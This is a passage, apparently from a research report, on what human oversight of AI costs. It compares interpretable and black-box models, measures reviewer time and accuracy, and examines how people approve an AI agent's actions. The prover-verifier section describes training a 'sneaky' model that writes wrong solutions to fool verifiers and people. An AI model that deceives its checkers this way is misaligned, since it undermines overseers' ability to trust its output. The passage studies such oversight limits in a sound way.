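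The overload experiments and the experiment with more and less persuasive wording tested only lay people. An estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment with or without a red message, because she has seen hundreds of other apartments. A loan officer might similarly spot a strange file. But experience gives less protection when the model errs on a combination of facts that even a professional has seldom seen.

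## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

A company may lose accuracy by choosing an interpretable model over a black box, even if its staff use the model well. Many writers treat this loss as normal. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* describes complex models as harder to understand but generally better at the task. *Explainable AI for Operational Research* (De Bock, Coussement and colleagues, 2023) also starts from a trade-off between performance and explainability.

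### The argument for a trade-off

A complex model can represent more patterns than a simple one. The argument is that an interpretable model misses some of these patterns because it has to be simple enough to follow, so a developer who insists on interpretability gives up accuracy.

The last step holds only if the extra patterns exist and the developer has enough data to learn them. Suppose a bank's points score deducts two points from every applicant with heavy debts. A black box could also learn that debts are dangerous only for people who are new in their jobs. If debts are equally dangerous for everyone, this flexibility doesn't improve accuracy. If the pattern is real but the bank has only 30 past borrowers with heavy debts and a new job, chance may hide it. With a true default rate of 20%, anywhere from 2 to 10 of the 30 might default, so the black box may learn a chance pattern and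 do worse on new applicants. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field, says that more complex models can be more accurate when the true relationship is complex and the data are plentiful and well spread.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly for data made up of meaningful facts such as age or income. She argues that when a dataset is limited, many different models often predict almost equally well. The larger and more varied this collection, called the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Rudin sees this as a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields, but there may not be one for a particular dataset. Finding one can also take a lot of computation and expertise.

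### Points scores and additive models

The bank's points score is sparse, meaning that it uses only a few facts. An algorithm can choose both the facts and the points in such a score. In one version, it looks for the model with the lowest value of

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × size of the model

The size is the number of facts or rules, and λ (lambda) is the accuracy the developer would give up to remove one of them. With λ = 0.01, each additional fact or rule has to prevent at least one error per hundred past cases.

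Rudin's example is a five-line score for the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It adds a point for being aged 18 to 24, for instance, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. Totals run from −1 (a risk of 11.9%) to 4 (95.3%), and each point adds 1 to the log-odds.

Points scores change in jumps. The loan score gives an applicant two points for 25 months in a job and none for 23. A generalized additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each feature:

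log-odds = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

The algorithm learns the curves from data, so predicted risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb. Users can read each curve separately because each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the others. But this means the model can't capture interactions between features. Among pneumonia patients, for example, having cancer raised the risk of death most for the youngest, which separate curves for age and cancer can't show. To include such interactions, developers can add terms for selected pairs of features, which users read as a coloured map.

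The prediction below is for an 86-year-old with pneumonia and a temperature above 41.5 °C. The size of the asthma term is invented, but the other figures come from a model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). All other contributions are set to zero for simplicity.

| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 |
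| Asthma | −0.20 |
| Total | −1.05 |

The probability of death is 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.05), or 26%. A doctor can see that the fever adds most to the risk and that asthma supposedly lowers it. If she sets the asthma term to zero, the total becomes −0.85 and the probability rises to 30%.

### The asthma pattern

The real model did learn to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Researchers first found this pattern in the mid-1990s, while trying to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features.

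But a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma meant a lower risk of death. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Using the pattern to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

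The researchers knew ways to correct a neural network's treatment of asthma, but they chose logistic regression because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the network had learned. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk by Caruana, explains that high accuracy on the test set did not give them enough confidence in the network. Asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model that rated them as low-risk would have scored well, and removing the pattern would, if anything, have lowered its measured accuracy.

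By 2015, additive models had made it easier to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Caruana and colleagues tested them on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients and on nearly 300,000 hospital records, which they used to predict which patients would return within 30 days. The table gives the AUC of each model. Random forests and boosted trees are black boxes that combine many decision trees.

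| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models matched or slightly beat the black boxes. The comparison left out neural networks, which in the 1990s had beaten logistic regression on the same pneumonia data by about 0.02, a slightly larger margin than that of the additive model with pairs here. The additive model also revealed two other suspicious patterns that the earlier project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more intensive care.

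An additive model can still be too large to read. The readmissions model had more than 4,000 terms, so the researchers explained each patient's predicted risk by showing only the terms that contributed most to it.

### Comparisons on tables of facts

In another of Rudin's examples, three simple rules predicted arrests within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending and that needs more than 130 inputs. The rules, tested on data from Broward County, Florida, predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. But COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and experts designed it without machine learning, so matching its accuracy is weak evidence of what a complex model could achieve. Rudin also cites studies in which standard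 machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones.

Staff have fewer chances to make typing errors when a model has fewer inputs. If they mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained more by interpreting the results, which helped them find and correct problems in the data. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest asked entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but interpretable models did just as well, and an additive model won a prize. Rudin wrote that she had never found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. She chose these cases, though, and several come from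 her own work.

The size of the gap can depend on how accuracy is measured. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared black-box and interpretable models at predicting which Portuguese students would fail and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. In both tasks, the best model of each kind differed by less than one percentage point in overall accuracy. But the researchers assumed that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they also measured accuracy among only the houses each model ranked highest. On that measure, the best black box was right about 85% of the time and the best interpretable model about 78%, which would mean about 70 more wasted visits per 1,000 inspections with the interpretable model. For students, both kinds of model scored 77% on the same measure.

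Bell and colleagues also asked people who worked in education or property to predict the models' outputs. The participants were no better at predicting the interpretable models than the black boxes, and they found the interpretable ones more confusing. An employer could therefore choose a decision tree over a more accurate black box without understanding the model any better.

In larger comparisons, interpretable models seem to lose accuracy fairly often, but not in most cases. INSEAD Knowledge describes a study of nearly 100 datasets in which researchers could use a more explainable model without losing accuracy in almost 70% of cases. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated a newer generation of additive models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) call the results strong evidence against a trade-off in *Interpretable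 ML Under the Microscope*.

Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but did not include a black-box model. Additive models were among the best at predicting numbers. In yes-or-no tasks, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which would do best, so a developer may have to try several. Methods that search for very small models took much longer to train, but training time does not increase with the number of decisions the model is used for.

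### Newer black-box models for tables

Many of these comparisons used tree-based models as the black box, but newer models, such as tabular foundation models, have since become more accurate. These are neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. They can then make predictions for a new table from examples with known outcomes, without further training. Because they have learned from other tables, they may pick up patterns that a single dataset is too small to reveal.

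TabArena, a public benchmark, compares models on 51 datasets. One of its measures is improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines for each dataset as

(model's error − lowest error of any model) ÷ model's error

The benchmark averages improvability over all datasets. For yes-or-no tasks, it measures error as 1 minus AUC, so a model with an AUC of 0.85 has an error of 0.15. If the best model has an error of 0.12 (an AUC of 0.88), the first model's improvability is 20%, because 0.12 is 20% lower than 0.15.

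*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives these results from the end of October 2026. The boosted trees, additive model and linear model are the versions that performed best after tuning and combining several models.

| Model | Type | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Tabular foundation model | 3.3% |
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Tabular foundation model | 7.6% |
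| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 16.7% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 17.8% |
| EBM | Additive model with pairs | 20.6% |
| Linear | Linear model | 33.8% |

By these averages, the additive model's error was roughly 5% higher than CatBoost's and more than 20% higher than LimiX-2's. The benchmark also rates models from head-to-head results, as chess players are rated. Based on those ratings, the additive model would beat CatBoost on about three datasets in ten and LimiX-2 on about one in fifty.

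Interpretable models have fallen further behind the best black boxes on this benchmark, probably because the best black boxes now make smaller errors. In June 2025, *TabArena* (2025) reported an improvability of 14.4% for the additive model and 7.6% for CatBoost, and both figures have since risen. Rudin's observation that simple and complex models perform about equally well still roughly holds when additive models are compared with boosted trees, but not when they are compared with the newest black boxes.

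The new models don't always score higher than older ones. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher than XGBoost on a small diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828), but the difference could be chance. It scored lower on two sets of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792). Researchers still know very little about how such models reach their predictions, according to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026).

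Some additive models may be too complicated to check. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the shapes these models learn are often so irregular that practitioners can't compare them with what they know about the subject. Koike's alternative allows only simple, smooth shapes for pairs of features. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those that include pairs of features. The extra simplicity may reduce accuracy only slightly, at least compared with other additive models.

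### Images, speech and free text

Points scores and additive models work best when each input means something by itself, as age does. A single pixel of an X-ray has no meaning by itself, so a radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for every pixel. A single instant of a sound recording has none either, and the meaning of a word often depends on the rest of the text. The strongest systems for images, speech and free text are large neural networks that learn features from the raw data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep networks generally perform best where data are plentiful.

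A hospital could have someone list the findings from each X-ray and feed them into a points score. But writing the list takes time that the AI was supposed to save, and the score can't use anything the list leaves out.

Developers can make part of an image network readable. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from, and the similarities they display are the ones they use to classify the bird. A user still can't follow how the network calculates the similarity between two heads, so this is less interpretable than a points score.

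### Language models trained to be easier to check

People can't follow the calculations inside a large language model, but developers can train it to write solutions that are easier to check, a property researchers call legibility. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and Chen, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment with primary-school maths problems, which found that training a model only to get the right answer can make its written solutions less legible.

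To counter this, they trained small "verifier" models to judge whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, while a "sneaky" model learned to write wrong solutions that fooled it. As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful model's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky model's, so the method also produces a model that is better at deceiving people.

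The helpful model became more accurate during training, but a model trained to be both correct and legible may end up less accurate than one trained only to be correct. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) attributes it partly to giving one model both goals. Its method leaves the problem-solving model unchanged and trains a second model to translate the solutions into a form that a verifier can check. This made solutions more legible without reducing the system's accuracy, though the evidence on legibility was only qualitative, and the researchers recommend testing it with people.

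A small loss of accuracy can be worth accepting if people catch more errors when a model's answers are easier to understand. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases and people catch 30% of its errors, so errors remain in 3.5% of cases. With a model that is easier to understand but wrong in 6% of cases, errors would remain in only 3% if people caught half of them without taking longer or rejecting more right answers.

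### Test accuracy and the final decision

A test set measures the accuracy of the model alone, not of the decisions people make with it. Suppose a bank's black box is wrong in 10% of cases and an additive model in 11%. The additive model makes ten more wrong recommendations per 1,000 applications. For the final decisions to be as accurate, its users' overrides must remove at least ten more errors, on balance, than overrides of the black box do.

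They might do so if they can see which facts the model already includes. For example, COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable score, judges would see that they need to consider the seriousness of the crime separately. They would also see that the score already includes age, which might keep them from counting it twice, as the radiologists did with their evidence. But Tapestry's allocators used an interpretable model to justify bad overrides, so an interpretable model does not guarantee better decisions.

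Adding an explanation to a black box does not reduce its test accuracy, because the model stays the same. But the explanation may be wrong. Rudin points out that an explanation program that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the model the other 10%. Even a program that reproduces every prediction may use different information from the model. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that this does not follow. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS could produce similar scores without using race.

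Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. To do this, they would have to try building an interpretable model, and others could judge whether the gain in accuracy was worth the loss of transparency.

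## How the cost depends on the task

Whether it is worthwhile to have a person check a model's output depends only partly on the model's accuracy. Paying an officer to check a short calculation may be worthwhile, while paying her to check a forty-page report by the same AI may waste money. It matters whether the person or the model is more accurate alone, and whether the task is to choose something or create it. Four other features of the task also matter: how much time there is, how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one, how long the output is, and how soon the result shows whether the decision was right.

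### The time available

A deadline shortens each review, but a hurried reviewer may catch fewer errors. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles in which online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien had its own symptoms and rules, such as one that allowed tranquillisers only for a patient with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. The score was one point for the best medicine, half a point for a correct but inferior one and nothing for a wrong one. A simulated AI, set to score 70% on average, recommended a medicine and named a symptom as its reason.

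In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer that turned red after the recommended 60 seconds per alien, though they could take longer. The table leaves out a group that saw a random mix of the three kinds of screen.

| What people saw | Score, no timer | Seconds, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 86 | 51% | 44 |
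| AI's answer first | 77% | 76 | 74% | 41 |
| AI's answer after their own | 79% | 79 | 76% | 55 |

People who saw the AI's answer first took about half as long with the timer. They followed the AI in 59% of cases where its answer was wrong or inferior, compared with 41% without the timer. Even so, their score fell by only three points, which could be due to chance, while people without AI scored 15 points lower. Under time pressure, following the AI prevented many of the mistakes people would have made alone.

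The cost of oversight depends on how much these participants improved on the AI's 70% score. Without a timer, those who saw the AI's answer first would score about 70 points more than the AI over 1,000 puzzles, for 21 hours of work. With a timer, they would score about 40 points more, for 11 hours. At the participants' pay of about $11 an hour, each extra point cost between $3 and $3.50 with or without the timer. Each of the 30 points lost to the timer would have cost about $3.70 to keep, so hurrying people saves money only if a wrong prescription costs less than that.

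Participants varied widely around those averages. With the timer, the half who most often followed the AI's wrong answers did not score significantly higher than the AI alone, but the other half did. People's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted fairly well which half they would be in for the last ten. An employer may therefore be paying some reviewers who, under a deadline, improve little, if at all, on the AI alone.

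A deadline may also keep affecting people after it ends. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Once they had worked under a timer, they stayed almost as fast without it. If staff do the same after a busy season, they will keep reviewing quickly and may not become careful again.

A deadline can also make people rely on the AI less. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which this usually happened when people gave their own answer first and then had little time to revise it. Perhaps people in a hurry stick with whichever answer they have first. All of this evidence comes from tasks with low stakes, and in the alien puzzles every relevant fact was on the screen. An emergency room doctor also has to collect the facts, and her patient may get worse while she checks.

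### Checking compared with doing

Verification cost matters most in relation to the work of producing the answer. If a person checks every answer from an AI and redoes the wrong ones, her time per case is

time to check + share of answers that are wrong × time to do the task

Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases. An accountant needs 20 minutes to write a complicated spreadsheet formula but can test one in a minute on figures whose total she knows. If she has the final say, checking every formula and rewriting the wrong ones, she spends an average of 1 + 10% × 20 = 3 minutes per formula. A doctor needs ten minutes to make a diagnosis and eight to check one, because she has to go through most of the same evidence. If she has the final say, she spends an average of 8 + 10% × 10 = 9 minutes per diagnosis, nearly as long as without the AI.

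Doctors in a trial from late 2023 saved little or no time by using OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT in addition to their usual reference sources. For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. The graders did not know who had used the model.

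| | Median score | Median time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual sources | 74% | 565 seconds |
| Doctors with GPT-4 as well | 76% | 519 seconds |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | – |

Doctors with GPT-4 did not differ significantly from doctors without it in either score or time. After adjustment, those with GPT-4 were 82 seconds faster per case, but the confidence interval ran from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower. GPT-4 alone scored significantly higher than both groups. On these cases, giving a doctor the final say took nearly nine minutes of the doctor's time and lowered the score by 16 points.

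The efficiency loss would be different in a real clinic. Other clinicians had already examined the patients and written up the relevant findings, and the researchers had refined the model's instructions. The marking also gave credit for writing down evidence for and against a diagnosis. A language model does this in seconds, while a doctor with six cases to finish in an hour may write less. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a doctor.

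The trial could not show why the doctors failed to benefit from the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that they may have written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those impressions, but notes that the trial had not tested these explanations. *From Tool to Teammate* addressed the first in 2025 by giving GPT-4 standing instructions for working with a clinician. The clinicians in that trial did clearly better with the AI than without it.

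Doctors also benefited from AI when deciding how to care for a patient rather than making a diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial of 92 doctors between November 2023 and April 2024, in which those with GPT-4 scored about 6 points higher on open-ended questions about treatment. The evidence that AI can improve doctors' answers is therefore stronger than it was in 2024, but Wang and colleagues' 2026 review still found no clear time savings.

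The alien puzzles had the opposite result from the 2023 trial, with people who saw the AI's recommendations scoring higher than the AI alone. They could check a recommendation within about a minute by seeing whether the symptom it named was present and whether the rule applied. But the AI was also only a few points better at the puzzles than people working without it, while GPT-4 was far better than the doctors at the written cases. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to vary how easy an answer is to check while keeping the AI's accuracy the same.

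### Long outputs

A longer output takes longer to read, and the reviewer also has to check that its parts agree with each other. A contract with five clauses has ten pairs of clauses that could conflict, and one with 20 clauses has 190. The work of checking can therefore grow faster than the text, even though the AI can write the extra pages in seconds.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best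 models available between February and June 2025.

Developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of almost 40%.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of review and clean-up and five of waiting. Developers also had to write prompts, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they had often read or tested code that they then threw away. One lost at least an hour this way before writing the code himself. Three-quarters said they read every line the AI wrote.

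The AI's code took more time to use because the AI lacked information that the developers knew but nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay so that older data would still work. The developers seemed to lose more time on tasks they already knew well, though the evidence for this was only moderate.

Earlier experiments with simpler tasks had found large time savings. In one by Sida Peng and colleagues (2023), developers using GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, built a basic web server 56% faster than those without it. Their code had to pass automatic tests that they could see, so they could quickly find out whether it worked. In the METR trial, other contributors also had to accept the code, and they cared about style, documentation and how well it fitted into a project with more than a million lines.

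The trial compared working with an AI to working without one, so it does not measure how much efficiency is lost to human oversight. To measure that, the researchers would have had to let the AI finish the tasks alone. In their preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but left out tests or documentation that the projects required.

### Later results with stronger AI

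The 19% slowdown is probably no longer a good estimate for current tools. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take him two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long each task had taken.

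Surveys suggest much larger gains but are weak evidence. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, possibly because they knew how badly developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed. Those developers were wrong by about 40 percentage points about work they had just finished, so office workers' estimates of the time AI saves them may be no better.

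A newer experiment shows how much the choice of model can matter when results are easy to check. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. They had to make an AI training program run faster, and could check each attempt by timing the program. No group worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much time either model saved. It also provides little evidence about the time needed to review code with faults that timing doesn't reveal.

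In companies, some of that cost has moved to the colleagues who review the code. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all. After adopting coding agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of code for review. But the number of tasks they completed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, included more comments and led to revisions more often.

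This is better evidence than the many figures that software vendors publish, although it was not a randomised experiment. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than those gains. The data has no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of these changes AI caused.

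The amount of code to read can become very large. *Vibe Coding* reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 accepted batches of code a week that contain no human-written code. Reviewing each for just ten minutes would take 217 hours a week, the work of more than five full-time reviewers. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that researchers expect better AI to relieve such bottlenecks. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so reviewers should have less to correct, but they still need time to read correct code, and companies now have more code.

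### How soon the result shows

An organisation has less reason to pay for checking decisions in advance if it can quickly spot and reverse the bad ones. Suppose an AI chooses headlines for an online shop and is wrong in 10% of cases, and a perfect check costs €3 per headline. If the shop can spot a bad headline from its sales figures within an hour, the mistake costs perhaps €20. Checking 1,000 headlines would then cost €3,000 and prevent €2,000 of losses, a net cost of €1 per headline. If the AI instead makes decisions whose mistakes are discovered after a year and cost €500 each, the same check saves a net €47 per decision. Spotting a mistake quickly helps less when it can't be reversed. For example, a bank may learn within minutes that it has paid a fraudster and still not get the money back.

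Early results also give reviewers feedback, which may improve their work, though Berger and colleagues' reanalysis found only weak evidence of this. People may also learn the wrong thing from a quick result. The developers in the METR trial soon saw whether their code worked, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI. They kept believing that AI made them faster, and their performance with Cursor showed no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Reviewers likewise can't tell whether an override helped, unless the firm learns the outcome whether or not they override the AI, as it does with a sales forecast.

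### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent uses tools to carry out several steps of a task itself, for example by running commands or sending messages. If a person has to approve every step, oversight takes more time as the number of steps grows. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required such approval by default until August 2026, and users might face dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

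According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most actions are harmless. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the available information was usually enough to recognize the danger.

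Testers also became less careful as the requests mounted up. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This raises the cost of catching each dangerous command. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer paid €36 an hour spends ten seconds on each request. Checking 1,000 requests then costs €100. Each dangerous command she catches costs about €590 if she catches 17% of them, and €2,000 if she catches 5%.

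These are a company's own figures, from an article explaining why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. Developers might be more careful with their own projects, though they might also be more used to clicking "approve".

Many users avoid spending time on approvals by letting the agent act without them. In data up to early 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The agent typically worked for only about 45 seconds without interruption, which leaves a waiting user little time for anything else. If she turns to other work, the agent may sit idle until she answers its next request.

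Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise the agent, but differently. They interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions), but in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among Anthropic's business customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions in the simplest tasks, but in only 67% of those in highly complex tasks. Step-by-step review therefore becomes less common as tasks get harder, perhaps because it would take too long.

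In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the number of requests is only one part of the burden. To judge a single command, a user has to keep in mind the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the command might affect, while also thinking about her own work. Agents produce plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, so developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

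The three also expect people to become worse at oversight over time, because leaving most of the work to an agent gives them less practice at the skills they need to judge it. Measuring minutes per case would not capture this loss. Their August 2026 paper is an argument based on other people's research, some of it on activities quite different from supervising an agent, such as writing essays with AI. Anthropic's experiment supports their claim about fatigue within a session, but it was too short to test for a loss of skill.

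### Task features and the direction of the effect

The table adds the number of actions to approve to the other four features.

| Feature of the task | Effect on oversight cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Little time to decide | Mixed: review is cheaper, but people follow more wrong answers | Moderate for puzzles, weak for real work |
| Checking takes almost as long as doing | Higher, because the reviewer repeats most of the work | Moderate: several trials with doctors, but none varied how easy it was to check |
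| Long output | Higher, because there is more to read and more that can conflict | Moderate for software, weak elsewhere |
| Mistakes show quickly and are reversible | Mixed: there is less harm to prevent, but reviewers can learn faster | Weak: mostly reasoning, with some evidence on feedback |
| Many separate actions to approve | Higher, because time adds up and attention falls | Moderate: one large experiment, by a company with an interest in the result |

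## Choosing which cases people review

Cases within a task can differ as much as tasks do. An AI that screens loan applications may have high confidence in most of its decisions and low confidence in a few, and most of its errors may be among those few. The bank can then use selective automation, in which the AI decides the high-confidence cases alone and people review the rest.

Suppose a bank's AI is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases and each error costs the bank €500. Reviewing a case takes €3 worth of an officer's time, and the officer always catches the error if there is one. Eight of the ten errors are among the 20 cases where the AI's confidence is lowest.

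| What the officer checks | Cost of checking | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0 | 10 | €5,000 |
| Every case | €3,000 | 0 | €3,000 |
| The 20 least certain cases | €60 | 2 | €1,060 |

Each error she catches costs €300 if she checks everything, but €7.50 if she checks only the uncertain cases. She also has more reason to stay alert when eight files in 20 contain a mistake. But the saving depends on the AI being uncertain about the cases it gets wrong, and on the officer doing better than the AI on those cases.

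### A rule for automating a case

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the paper on amateur fact-checkers, Agarwal and colleagues turn these conditions into a rule. For each case, the AI gives a probability *x* that the answer is yes, for example that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it answers yes when *x* is above 50% and no otherwise, so it is right with probability

max(x, 1 − x)

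At x = 0.2, for instance, it answers no and is right 80% of the time. The researchers compare this with V(x), the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing the probability *x*. An organisation can measure V(x) by showing people the AI's probabilities on cases with known answers and recording how often they are right at each level. The AI should then decide alone wherever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

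When x = 0.95 for a statement, the AI calls it true and is right 95% of the time. People who see "95%" could match that by always agreeing, but some will overrule the AI. If they are right 89% of the time, automating 100 such statements prevents six errors and saves the time people would have spent reviewing them.

At x = 0.55, the AI alone is right 55% of the time. People in the experiment were right about 63% of the time at this level, so sending 100 such statements to a person prevents about eight errors.

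If people weighed evidence perfectly, automation could save time but could not make decisions more accurate. The rule automates cases only because real people, like the radiologists and the amateur fact-checkers, give the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion.

The rule also ignores review time. To minimise the oversight cost, a bank would send a case to an officer only if

(V(x) − max(x, 1 − x)) × cost of an error > review time × wage

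At €500 per error and €3 per review, a review is worth its cost only if the officer is at least 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI. An eight-point advantage saves an average of €40 per case before the cost of the review, but a half-point advantage saves only €2.50, so the AI should decide those cases.

### Calibration

The rule works only if the AI's probabilities are calibrated, so that 95% of the statements it rates at 95% are true. Many models' raw scores are not calibrated. Suppose a model gave a raw score of 99% to 1,000 past statements, of which 900 were true, and people judge 92% of such statements correctly. A person should decide these cases because the model is right only 90% of the time, but using the raw score would leave them to the AI.

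An organisation can correct this with past cases whose answers it knows. It groups cases with similar raw scores and replaces each score with the share of yes answers in its group. Agarwal and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-4o with 200 groups.

Selective automation saves the most work when many of the AI's probabilities are close to 0% or 100% and still calibrated. Calibration alone does not make an AI useful for sorting cases. If 65% of all statements are true, an AI that rates every statement at 65% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which statements a person should review.

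### The fact-checking experiment

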